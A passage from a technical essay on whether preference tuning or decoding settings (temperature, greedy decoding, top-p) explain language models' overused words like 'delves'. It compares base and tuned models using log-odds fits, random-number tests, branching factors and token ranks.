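| 4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

The best-fitting line for "explores" has a slope of 2.0 and a shift of 0.0. Tuning doubled the base model's preference in each slot, so "explores" extended its lead where it was already ahead and fell further behind in slots 1 and 2, where "examines" was ahead. Sharpening alone therefore turns a word into a habit only if the base model prefers it in nearly every slot.

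For "delves into", the slope is also 2.0, but the shift is 5.0. The base model gave it a lower probability than "examines" in all five slots, and the tuned model gives it a higher one in four. At β = 0.02, a shift of 5.0 requires a reward gap of only 0.1, which corresponds to raters preferring "delves into" 52.5% of the time.

The slope and the shift can be separated only if the slots differ in their base log-odds. If the base model gave a verb log-odds of about 1 in every slot and the tuned model gave it 3, a slope of 3 with no shift would fit as well as a slope of 1 with a shift of 2. The shift also depends on the comparison verb. A reward that penalised "examines" would raise the log-odds of both "explores" and "delves into" against it, so the analysis needs a second comparison verb. Slots from the same document resemble each other, so the uncertainty of the fitted line should be estimated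 by resampling whole documents.

The plot starts at the base model, not the reference model, so some of the slope or shift may come from supervised fine-tuning. If the developer has published the model from between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, a separate plot for each stage shows how much each contributed.

### Errors and how to recognise them

Tuned models normally receive a request inside a *chat template*, a fixed layout with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, while base models receive plain text. If only one model gets a template, a difference in format can look like an effect of tuning. Sometimes a very low total probability for the set reveals the problem. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B began its turn with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, with a probability of 0.99965, which left a total of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the numbers. Closing that block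 in the template solved the problem. To put both models at the same point, Ansari also started the tuned models' answers with "Answer: " and gave the base models a prompt of worked examples that ended where a number had to follow.

Word slots can be tested in two layouts. In the first, the tuned model gets the context in its own turn as the beginning of its answer, and the base model gets the same request and partial answer as plain text. In the second, both models get the bare passage without a template. If the slope or the shift appears in only one layout, the format is at least partly responsible.

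A tuned model's own earlier text can also make a word more likely. Once "delves" has appeared in the introduction, a second "delves" may result more from the first than from tuning. The rise of "radar" in Juzek and Ward's counts was a similar case of text carrying over. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) isolates this kind of effect in grammar by comparing a response's grammatical overlap with the text that actually preceded it to its overlap with an unrelated text. In all sixteen models tested, the extra overlap with the real text was larger for rarer grammatical rules. If words behave the same way, the effect would be strongest for the rare verbs that matter most here.

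To check whether a shift comes from the model's own earlier wording, researchers can test human-written and model-written contexts and analyse them separately. The human passages should predate ChatGPT, since later ones may contain model output. A shift that appears in the human passages cannot come from the model's earlier wording. If it appears only in the model-written ones, researchers can replace the earlier sentences with an unrelated passage that lacks the word and see whether the shift remains.

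Noise in the base log-odds flattens the fitted line. The log-odds are computed without sampling error, but the base model's preference in a particular slot also depends on details of wording that may not affect the tuned model in the same way. If the true base log-odds vary across slots with variance V and these details add variance N, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by V/(V + N). With a true slope of 1.5 and N half as large as V, the fitted slope is 1.0, which hides the amplification. The fit can also show a false shift, which makes an amplified preference look like an installed one. If the base log-odds average 2, a true slope of 1.5 with no shift gives tuned log-odds that average 3, and a fitted line of slope 1.0 then has a shift of 1.0.

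Scoring each slot twice in the base model, with two different openings before the same final sentences, gives an estimate of the loss. If the accidental variation in the two versions is independent, the correlation between the two sets of log-odds is an estimate of V/(V + N), and dividing the fitted slope by this correlation corrects the error. A correlation well below 1 suggests that the loss is large.

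Rounding adds a little noise. Ansari ran the same models on two machines that stored numbers in different 16-bit formats, and the machines disagreed about the most likely integer in 3.8% of 3,715 comparisons. At low temperatures the distributions usually matched exactly, but when two candidates were nearly tied, a rounding difference could reverse the winner. Comparisons are more reliable when both models run in the same format and on the same software, and when a near-tie is not counted as a change in the preferred word.

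A candidate set can also omit the main competing word. If the four verbs together hold 40% of the base model's probability and 4% of the tuned model's, but their shares within the set stay the same, tuning will appear to have had no effect, although the tuned model now nearly always writes something else. Normalised shares were misleading for Ansari's Mistral-7B base model, whose distribution over the numbers from 1 to 30 looked more even than that of any model in the main analysis but described only the 2.7% of output that was a bare number. When the totals differ, the likeliest next words under each model can be listed, and any that pass the substitution test added to the set.

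### What token ranks can and cannot show

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, use a simpler comparison that needs no list of synonyms. The tuned model answers a request by greedy decoding. At each position, the base model receives the same request and preceding tokens, and the *base rank* is the rank of the tuned model's token by probability under the base model. A position is *unshifted* if the base rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is above 3. They also record the base model's probability for the token and the KL divergence between the two models' distributions.

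Because the method covers every token of every answer, it is a good way to find words whose rank has changed. A word that often appears in shifted positions is a candidate for an installed preference. But base rank does not measure how concentrated the probability is. A verb whose probability rises from 40% to 98% still has a base rank of 1, so the position counts as unshifted even though the alternatives have almost disappeared. In the table of three tuned models in the first section, ranks would reveal the new favourite of models B and C but would not distinguish B, which had narrowed its choice, from C, which had not.

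A low ranking under the base model need not mean a large change either. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, used the same cutoff of 3 and found that base and tuned models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. On mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70b gave its top token a probability below 0.1, it disagreed with its tuned version more than 90% of the time. In such a position, the fourth-ranked token might have a probability of 0.07 against 0.09 for the top token, a gap of only 0.25 in log-odds. The cutoff counts this position as shifted, just as it would one where the probabilities were 0.001 and 0.99, a gap of 6.9.

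Ranks are also computed over the whole vocabulary, so "explores" may rank fifth, behind "presents", "proposes" and other verbs that would not suit the sentence, and still rank above all its near-synonyms. When a word has several tokens, only the first reflects the choice of word. Most models will continue "del" with "ves", so the later tokens only add unshifted positions. Because the contexts are the tuned model's own answers, earlier text affects every rank.

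The base model's probability for the token avoids the problem of near-ties because it measures how likely the word was before tuning. Measuring how much tuning changed that probability also requires the tuned model's value, and checking whether the word gained at the expense of its near-synonyms requires both models' probabilities for each of them.

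## What comparisons of base and tuned models show

Most comparisons of base and tuned models find that tuning narrows the choice of the next word. Results are more mixed on whether the tuned model's most likely word was already the base model's most likely word, and few of the comparisons were designed to test this.

### Random numbers

A request for a random number between 1 and 30 resembles a word slot in that no answer is better than another, so any preference comes from the model. Ansari computed the probability of every answer for 15 open models, each in a base and a tuned version, at a temperature of 1 and without truncation. Ansari measured narrowing by the total variation distance from an even spread, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each number's probability and 1/30, and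 it reaches its maximum of 0.967 when one number has all the probability.

All 15 tuned models were further from an even spread than their base models. The distance rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B and most in gemma-3-4b, whose tuned version answers 17 with a probability of 0.9996. But the favourite number stayed the same in only three pairs, which are at the bottom of the table, below four of the others.

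| | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Three matches are about what chance would produce, since randomly shuffling the 15 tuned favourites among the pairs would give 3.5 on average. Chance matches are this common because seven of the tuned models favour 17, three favour 15 and three favour 14, and 17 and 15 are also common favourites among the base models. So at this range, knowing the base model's favourite does not help to predict the tuned model's.

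Some base models only slightly preferred the number that tuning displaced. OLMo-2-7B's base model gave its top number 4.5%, against 3.3% under an even spread, so a small shift could have replaced it. But tuning caused large shifts. In the base version of gemma-3-4b, 17 had a probability of 3.1% and the favourite, 5, had 6.0%, so the log-odds of 17 against 5 were −0.67. In the tuned version the log-odds are at least 7.8, a reversal that sharpening cannot produce. In Qwen3-1.7B, tuning overturned a clear preference. The base model chose 17 about 18% of the time, more than five times its even share, while the tuned model chooses 17 0.04% of the time and 15 99.3% of the time.

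Only the Qwen3-8B pair clearly shows an amplified preference, with the probability of 17 rising from 20% to 96%. SmolLM2-1.7B also kept its preference for 17, but the probability rose only from 5.7% to 7.0%.

Results differ for shorter ranges, which are closer to a word slot with four or five candidates. When Ansari asked for a number from 1 to 5, 13 of 16 base models favoured 3, and so did 30 of 33 tuned cases (most tuned models appear twice, in two prompt formats). Even if the exceptions fell as unfavourably as possible, at least nine of the 15 pairs must have kept 3 as their favourite. The median distance from an even spread rose from 0.18 in the base models to 0.68 in the tuned ones, so at this range tuning mostly enlarged a preference that the base model already had. For numbers from 1 to 10, the same reasoning establishes only that at least five pairs kept 7.

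Two of the habits that Ansari describes show that tuning can amplify one preference and create another in the same models. Base models already avoided the first and last numbers of a range, giving them only 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average number in between, and tuned models gave them almost no probability. The models began to avoid round numbers only after tuning. In the range from 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about 0.92 times the probability they would have if every number were equally likely, and tuned models gave them almost none.

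Numbers are an imperfect substitute for synonyms. When asked for a *random* number, people tend to favor ones that look random. In the older survey data that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. Tuning may have taught the models a similar idea of what looks random, which has no counterpart in the choice between "explores" and "examines". Synonyms also differ in how common they are, and a base model's preference among them changes from sentence to sentence. Many of Ansari's base models spread their choices almost evenly across the numbers, leaving little preference for tuning to sharpen, so these results may understate how often tuning amplifies a preference between words. Ansari tested only numbers and only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and leaves open whether the findings extend to other choices or larger models.

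### How many next words remain plausible

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing of next-token distributions in ordinary generated text. Their *branching factor* is the exponential of the model's average entropy per token, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. A branching factor of 4 means the average entropy equals that of an even choice among four tokens.

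The branching factor measures how much a model's word choice has narrowed, but not which word it favours. In the first section's table of invented probabilities, the base model's four verb probabilities correspond to 3.4 equally likely verbs. Models A and B both score 1.1, although only A kept the base model's favourite. Model C has a new favourite but scores 3.4, the same as the base model.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories and continuations of random characters. The base models' branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, was usually two to five times that of the tuned models. At the start of an output the difference could reach a factor of ten, with a branching factor of 12 in the base model and 1.2 in the tuned one. Tuning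 affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. The effect was mildest in the OLMo 2 family.

Some narrowing happens without tuning. The branching factor also fell as an output grew longer, in base and tuned models alike, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. They conclude that a model narrows its own choices by conditioning on its own text, and that tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper. A late paragraph in a long answer is therefore a poor place to look for the effect of tuning on a suspected verbal tic, because the base model would have narrowed by then too.

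The average over all tokens also doesn't show how uncertain the choice is at any particular position. A 200-token output with a branching factor of 1.2 could have slightly uncertain choices at all 200 positions, or 190 certain positions and ten with 38 plausible continuations each. Only a few tokens in an abstract are choices between near-synonyms, so a drop in the average may come entirely from other positions, such as those in the opening phrase or those that determine the order of the points. Yang and colleagues note that the branching factor does not measure whether two wordings mean the same thing. A fall could therefore reflect fewer ideas, fewer ways to express them, or both.

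In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues let the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers and had the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply one word whenever the base model was uncertain about the next token. Most of these insertions came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped afterwards. They take this to support the hypothesis that tuning mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already narrow. If the hypothesis also holds for verbs, a base model might readily choose "delves into" once the preceding text sounds like an assistant. The measured effect of tuning on the choice of verb would then be small after an assistant-style opening and larger after a passage by a human author. The experiment measured only the spread of the predictions, so it does not show that the base model goes on to choose the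 same words as a tuned one.

### Where the tuned model's words ranked before tuning

Rank comparisons show more directly which word became dominant. Sharpening alone can make a word dominant only if it already ranked above its near-synonyms in the base model. Such a word will have a base rank of 1 unless other kinds of words fit the position better, and even then its rank should seldom fall below 3. A word that tuning installed can start at any rank, but one that tuning has moved a long way will usually start below 3.

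In 2023, Lin and colleagues applied their test to Llama-2-7b and its chat version, using 1,000 requests. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely token in 77.7% of positions and among its three most likely in 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% of positions counted as shifted. Two other pairs, based on Llama 2 and Mistral and tuned only by supervised fine-tuning, also had few shifted positions, and many of the same words appeared in those positions. Words that carried the content of an answer mostly did not shift. In an answer about a dog breed, for instance, "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size were also the base model's most likely tokens.

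The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, including "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember" and the beginnings of apologies and refusals. Judging by rank, tuning seems to have introduced the most typical vocabulary of a chat model, so a verbal habit that resembles these words probably did not grow from a word the base model already ranked first.

That inference has limits, because most of the words on the list do not compete with synonyms. A base model that receives a question may repeat it or add more questions, so "Thank you for asking" replaces a different kind of text, not another way of saying thanks. "However" is an exception, since "But" or "Still" would often fit. Its low rank shows that other words were more likely in the base model, but those words could have begun a sentence that makes no contrast. The first word of a sentence is also hard to predict, so a low rank there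 may reflect only a small difference in probability.

The overall percentages are little help in judging any one word, because verbal tics are rare. Even after tuning, Llama 3.2 used the verb "underscore" only about once in 8,000 words in Juzek and Ward's later counts. Shifted positions make up about one token in 13, so a word that rare could be shifted every time it appears, or never, without visibly changing the total. To find out how often a particular word is shifted, a researcher has to check how the base model ranked it at the positions where it occurs.

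Lin and colleagues also found that the two models differ most at the start of an answer. As the answer goes on, the KL divergence between them falls and the base model assigns a higher probability to the tuned model's token. The branching-factor results also showed the largest gap in the opening tokens. The verb in "This paper explores" is one of the first few words of an abstract, where tuning has changed the probabilities most.

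Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the same kind of test to models trained on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, compared with 95.1% after reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that rewarded correct results. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the few positions where this type of reinforcement learning changes the probabilities a great deal. Even there, training mostly reordered and amplified tokens that were already plausible under the base model and seldom promoted unlikely ones.

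Both results fit the idea that reinforcement learning enlarges existing preferences, but they apply only in part to verbal tics. The reward in this kind of training depends on whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer can use "explores" or "examines", whereas a reward learned from human raters can favour a word directly. The models that Zhang and colleagues started from, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, had also already been tuned, so they were not base models in the sense used here. And even if training only reorders plausible tokens, it can make a different one the most likely.

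### Where the overused words came from

Unlike the comparisons described so far, Juzek and Ward's 2024 study started from words that people had noticed. They looked for evidence on several of the possible causes of the overuse of their 21 words.

They first asked whether the words were common in the text that models learn from. They could not inspect ChatGPT's training data, so they counted the words in scientific abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection made up mostly of news. ChatGPT-3.5 used the words far more often than they appeared in any of these sources. "Delves", for example, occurred 0.21 times per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020. A base model that reproduced that rate would be unlikely to make "delves" its first choice in a common context, which suggests that later training added the preference for this word. But almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common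 in the years before ChatGPT, so recent text may have contained a slight preference for them.

Juzek and Ward also checked whether the words are typical of some regional variety of English, since journalists had suggested that ChatGPT learned "delve" from evaluators in countries such as Nigeria. They found no support for this in a corpus of regional Englishes. But the test was weak for the rarest words, because most of the regional samples contain only about a million words. At its PubMed rate, "delves" would be expected to appear less than once in a sample of that size, and only about once if it were five times as common in one region.

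Llama 2 has a base and a chat version with the same architecture, so a difference between the two must come from the tuning. Juzek and Ward gave both versions their 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's rewrites of them, and calculated a per-word entropy, which they interpret as how surprising the text is to the model. The base model's entropy was almost the same for the human abstracts (1.616) and the rewrites (1.633). The chat model's was lower for both, at 1.051 for the human abstracts and 0.886 for the rewrites, which contain the overused words.

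Juzek and Ward conclude that architecture and algorithms are probably not the main causes, and that fine-tuning and RLHF may be important. They still suspect that the other factors have some influence, and acknowledge that any other feature of ChatGPT's prose could explain the difference. The comparison cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training, because the chat model had been through both.

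The paper's formula for entropy also doesn't match its reported values. The formula multiplies each log-probability by the probability itself, and the average of −p·log₂(p) over the words of a text cannot exceed 0.53 bits per token, but the reported values are well above that. Juzek and Ward probably computed the entropy of the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary at each token, then averaged the results. If so, the figures measure how widely each model spreads its probability while reading, as the branching factor does, and not how unlikely the text was. They would still show that the chat model is more certain than the base model, especially when it reads text by another chat model, but they would be weaker evidence that tuning taught Llama to expect ChatGPT's vocabulary.

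Finally, Juzek and Ward looked for the slight preference in human raters, in a smaller forerunner of their 2025 experiment. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none, and asked 201 participants in India which they preferred. After exclusions, 607 ratings of 30 pairs remained. When the abstract with the overused words had "delve" in its opening sentence, about 58% of ratings favored the other abstract. In the remaining pairs, about 52% favored the abstract with the overused words, which was far from a significant difference (p = 0.65). That 52% agrees with the 2025 result, but with so few ratings it is equally compatible with no preference or a moderate one in either direction. The method also put the overused words at a disadvantage, because requiring "surpasses" in an abstract that compares nothing makes the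 abstract worse.

### Studies that point the other way

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that tuning does not make a model's style diverge further from human writing. The study counts 24 features, among them headers, bullet points, em dashes and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs per model at a temperature of 0.7. It divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in a sample of pretraining text and averages the 24 ratios. An average of 1 means that, on average, the features are as common in the model's outputs as in the sample. The study includes base and tuned versions of four models.

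| | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the four differences is significant, and Mahapatra concludes that divergence does not depend on tuning. But a test that cannot detect a thirteenfold increase has very little power. The OLMo result shows why. The tuned model writes headers about 2,097 times as often as the human sample does. Headers alone contribute 87 of the 104.6 points in the model's average, and "in conclusion" contributes another 10.

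A t-test on the average difference can hardly reach significance when the numbers are this skewed. If one feature out of 24 accounts for the whole difference between two models, a larger difference raises the average and its standard error in the same proportion. The t-statistic, which is the ratio of the two, stays at 1 and the p-value at about 0.33, however large the difference becomes. A rough calculation from the published OLMo figures gives a t-statistic of 1.1 and a p-value just under 0.3, close to the reported 0.26. Testing the logarithm of each feature's ratio between the models would reduce the influence of the headers and make a difference easier to detect.

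The table is therefore no evidence that tuning leaves style unchanged. Divergence grew after tuning in three of the four pairs, by factors of 2.4 to 13, and fell slightly in the other, but four pairs are too few to establish a general increase.

Of the 13 models in the study, the base model Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" most, at nearly 180 times the rate in human text. It also began sentences with "However" more often than any other model, although Lin and colleagues found that tuning had shifted the use of that word in other models. If a base model already overuses a phrase, its tuned version may have inherited the habit, possibly in amplified form. Recent base models may also have learned "delve into" from chat-model output in their pretraining text. The preference for it could then be slight or absent in an earlier model's pretraining text and quite strong in a later model's.

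The ratio of 180 is uncertain. For models whose pretraining data are not public, including Llama, Mahapatra used The Pile, a public collection of text from many genres, as the human baseline. The models were asked to write about a range of topics and mostly produced explanations. Explanatory text by people also contains more headers and more sentences like "this article delves into" than a mixed sample does. Mahapatra calls this difference *context shift* and regards it as the main source of the largest ratios. Under this alternative to the slight-preference explanation, a model makes ordinary choices for its genre but writes that genre more often than people do. But context shift can't be distinguished from a real preference without a matched baseline, and it doesn't explain why a base model and its tuned version differ when both receive the same requests.

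In September 2026, Skobelev, Fithian and Han reported that fine-tuned models can spread their probability too widely (over-dispersion) as well as too narrowly (mode collapse). A researcher therefore cannot assume that tuning narrowed the choice in a given model, even if a word appears suspiciously often.

### Real synonyms in the same slots

None of these studies scored a set of real near-synonyms in the same slots under both versions of a model. Ansari compared complete distributions in matched pairs, but over numbers. The branching factor and the token ranks were measured at every position in running prose, without lists of interchangeable words. Juzek and Ward counted actual words and phrases, as did Mahapatra, but in whole texts rather than within slots.

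For a word such as "delves", the evidence therefore has to come from several models and several measures. The word is rare in human text, which suggests that tuning created the preference. But it is frequent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that pretraining had already produced the preference, at least in that model. Measuring the log-odds of "delves into" against "explores" and "examines" in the base and tuned versions of a single model family would settle which explanation is right for that family. The OLMo 2 developers have published their base models and the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so a researcher could run this test at each stage without access to any company's private models.

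## What temperature and truncation add

Juzek and Ward (2024) list generation settings such as temperature among the possible causes of overused words. These settings act on probabilities that training has already fixed, so their added effect can be calculated separately.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Because a temperature T divides the log-odds of two words by T, it raises their odds to the power 1/T. When each word is a single token,

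P_T(w₁)/P_T(w₂) = (P(w₁)/P(w₂))^(1/T)

where P is the probability at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as a sharpening exponent of 2, and a temperature of 0.7 the same effect as an exponent of 1.43.

In the earlier calculation from Juzek and Ward's ratings, a reward gap of 0.096 at β = 0.1 turned an even choice between two words into a 72-to-28 split, or log-odds of 0.96. The table shows how lower temperatures change that choice and three others.

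| Leading word's share at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.3 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% | 100% |
| 57% | 60% | 64% | 72% | 100% |
| 72% | 80% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| 98% | 99.6% | 99.96% | over 99.99% | 100% |

A low temperature adds most to a moderate preference. At T = 0.5, the 72% share gains 15 points. The 51% share gains only one point because there is little preference to multiply, and the 98% share gains only two because it is already close to 100%.

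Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word, however small its lead. Sampling would need a temperature below 0.01 to raise a word's share from 51% to 99% in a two-word choice. With greedy decoding, a base model with that slight lean and no preference training would write "explores" in that slot every time. In Ansari's test, the base version of OLMo-2-7B gave its most common number only 4.5% of the time, yet greedy decoding would return that number every time and make the model as repetitive as the tuned gemma-3-4b.

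Greedy decoding fixes the choice in each slot, but the favored word may change from slot to slot. A slight lean therefore becomes a verbal tic only where it has the same direction in nearly every slot. In the earlier example of five slots, the base model's log-odds for "explores" against "examines" ranged from −1.0 to 1.5. Sampling at T = 1 would produce "explores" 56% of the time on average, and greedy decoding would produce it in three of the five slots, or 60%.

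Such a habit is also fragile, because rounding differences between machines can reverse a near-tie. Under greedy decoding, Ansari's two machines favoured different numbers in 8 of 125 comparisons. A word preferred 51 to 49 could appear every time on one machine and never on another.

### How truncation deletes a synonym

Top-k and top-p sampling remove the less likely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Ansari's implementation applies the temperature before truncating, so a low temperature can push a word below the cutoff. Suppose "explores" and "examines" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 72% and 28%, and top-p is 0.9. At T = 1 both words survive. At T = 0.4 "explores" has about 91%, which reaches the threshold alone, so top-p removes "examines". Without truncation, "examines" would still appear in about one text out of twelve.

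Top-k sampling can also remove a word that is only slightly less likely than the ones it keeps. Dozens of verbs can follow "This paper", but with k set to 10, the eleventh most likely can't be sampled even if it is nearly as likely as the tenth.

The measured effects of top-p are mostly small. Ansari compared each distribution over the numbers from 1 to 30 at T = 1 with and without top-p 0.95. Truncation added a median of 0.035, and at most 0.082, to the total variation distance from a uniform distribution. Tuning added a median of 0.48 across the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. At T = 0.7, truncation again added a median of 0.035.

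Qwen3-0.6B, a small tuned model, responded much more strongly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the probability of its top answer from 0.358 to 0.579. Adding top-p 0.95 raised it to 0.799 and cut the number of possible answers from 30 to 5. On the other machine, the same truncation raised the top answer's probability only from 0.581 to 0.683 and left 11 answers, because rounding differences changed which answers near the cutoff were kept.

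The effect is probably large because bare numbers held only about 15% of the model's probability at that temperature, with the rest going to other openings, such as "Sure". Top-p 0.95 discards the least likely tokens in the whole vocabulary, which together hold roughly 5% of the total probability, and that can be a third of what the numbers held. Word choices in prose are more like this case than the typical one, since a set of near-synonyms after "This paper" may together hold only 5% of the probability. The median of 0.035 comes mostly from models that answered with a number most of the time, so it may understate what truncation does to a rare verb.

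### Tokens, words and whole texts

The rule that temperature raises odds to the power 1/T is exact for single tokens but not for words made of several tokens, so Ansari recalculates the probabilities at every token position for each setting.

In the earlier scoring example, "explores" was a single token with a probability of 0.020. "Investigates" was less likely, at about 0.0125, because it began with "investig", at 0.025, and continued with "ates" only half the time. At T = 0.5, the odds of "investig" against "explores" rise from 1.25 to 1.56. If two other endings have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, the probability of "ates" rises from 0.50 to 0.66. "Investigates" is then slightly more likely than "explores", with odds of 1.03. Greedy decoding would also choose "investig" over "explores" and then complete it with "ates". A word with a common first token can therefore become a habit even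 if a synonym is more likely at T = 1 and training never rewarded the word.

A similar difference separates temperature from the sharpening that training can cause. A reward for familiar wording, as in the formula with the exponent 1 + α/β, sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Temperature sharpens one token at a time and takes no account of what may follow. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the next-token probabilities that result from raising whole texts to a power a:

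P_a(x) is proportional to P(x)^a · ζ(x), where ζ(x) = Σ P(completion | x)^a

The sum runs over every way the text could continue after x. Without the factor ζ, this is sampling at temperature 1/a. ζ is large when one continuation is much more likely than the rest and small when many continuations share the probability.

Low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, so it can favour a different word than sharpening the probabilities of whole texts would. Suppose a model gives "explores" a probability of 55% and "examines" 45%. "Explores" has five equally likely completions, while "examines" has two, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Sampling at T = 0.5 raises "explores" to 60%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and renormalising instead raises "examines" to 73%, because the sum of the squared completion probabilities, ζ, is 0.82 for "examines" and 0.20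 for "explores". *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gives a two-token example in which the two methods also favour opposite tokens. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the methods coincide only at the last token, where no continuation remains.

Sharpening the distribution over whole texts keeps the texts in the same order of probability but can change the ranking of the words that could fill a slot. In this invented example, the extra factor would add 1.4 to the log-odds of "examines" in the plot of tuned against base log-odds. This would look like a preference learned from raters, although no rater liked the word. The effect should normally be smaller, because near-synonyms usually lead to similar continuations. But a small shift in the plot is not enough to show that the reward favoured the word itself.

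### Raising the temperature again

Raising the temperature should shrink a preference and bring back the lost synonyms, but once tuning has concentrated the choice, the temperature would have to be very high. If two synonyms were split 57 to 43 in the base model and 98 to 2 after tuning, it would take a temperature of about 13.5 to restore the original split.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o by stating a distribution in the prompt and asking for one draw from it, 200 times at T = 1. When the prompt gave option A 70% and option B 30%, the model answered A all 200 times. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B all 200 times. The log-odds between its top two answers were 14.75, so recovering the 70 to 30 split would take a temperature near 17. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service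 allows, the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1.

The same model could describe the distributions accurately. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probabilities themselves, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03. It was between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time. The prompts had supplied the percentages, which are easy to repeat, but describing also worked better on 100 Pew opinion survey questions where the prompt did not give the answer. The distance from the human responses was 0.22 when the model described them and 0.46 when it answered 100 times in the role of different respondents.

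Changing the decoding settings barely helped on the survey questions. On a subset of 13 of them, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance from 0.479 to 0.463, and no top-p value changed it by more than 0.007. Banning a favourite answer led to another favourite. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers, and when the prompt forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

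These results apply only partly to synonyms. The prompts asked for letters and numbers, and telling the model to follow a distribution widened the gap between A and B from 6.50 to 14.75. The gap between synonyms in ordinary prose may be much smaller. Models also differ, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing 47 in every call and GPT-5.4 choosing its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls.

Temperature also cannot reverse a model's preference between two words. In a follow-up study, *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature moves that figure towards 0.5 and never below it. The researchers also trained the model on groups of 64 answers, with a higher reward for outcomes that the group had produced too rarely. On 100 targets from kinds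 of distribution not covered in that training, this removed 36% of the error, while the best temperature for each target, chosen using the correct distribution, removed only 19%.

If preference training has made "delves into" more likely than "explores", a higher temperature narrows the gap but cannot make "explores" the more likely choice again, as it was in the base model.

High temperatures also make unsuitable words more likely. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens are each a hundred-millionth as likely as the favourite at T = 1, their combined probability is only 0.0005 times the favourite's. At T = 2 each is a ten-thousandth as likely, and together they are five times as likely as the favourite. *Beware of Words* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's vocabulary, found so many invalid words at temperatures of 1.4 and above that the text was useless. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their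 Training Data?* (2026) reports a subtler problem with the OLMo model. At a temperature of about 1.9, the model's continuations had the same entropy as the training text, but more of them fell outside the training text's range.

### Telling decoding from training

Decoding can turn a base model's slight preference for a word into a habit, most easily when decoding is greedy and in slots where the model consistently favors that word. It does little to explain why a word already dominates its slots in a tuned model at T = 1. Ansari's tuned models and those in the branching-factor study had already narrowed their choices at that temperature. Decoding settings matter most for tuned models that still spread probability across several words, such as Qwen3-0.6B.

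There is less evidence from running text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares generated English and Czech with human collections, found that vocabulary was at least as varied at T = 1 as at T = 0 in every case but one. Several Anthropic models came close to human variety at both settings. The measure counts distinct words in windows of 100 words, so it would not detect a verb that appears once in every abstract.

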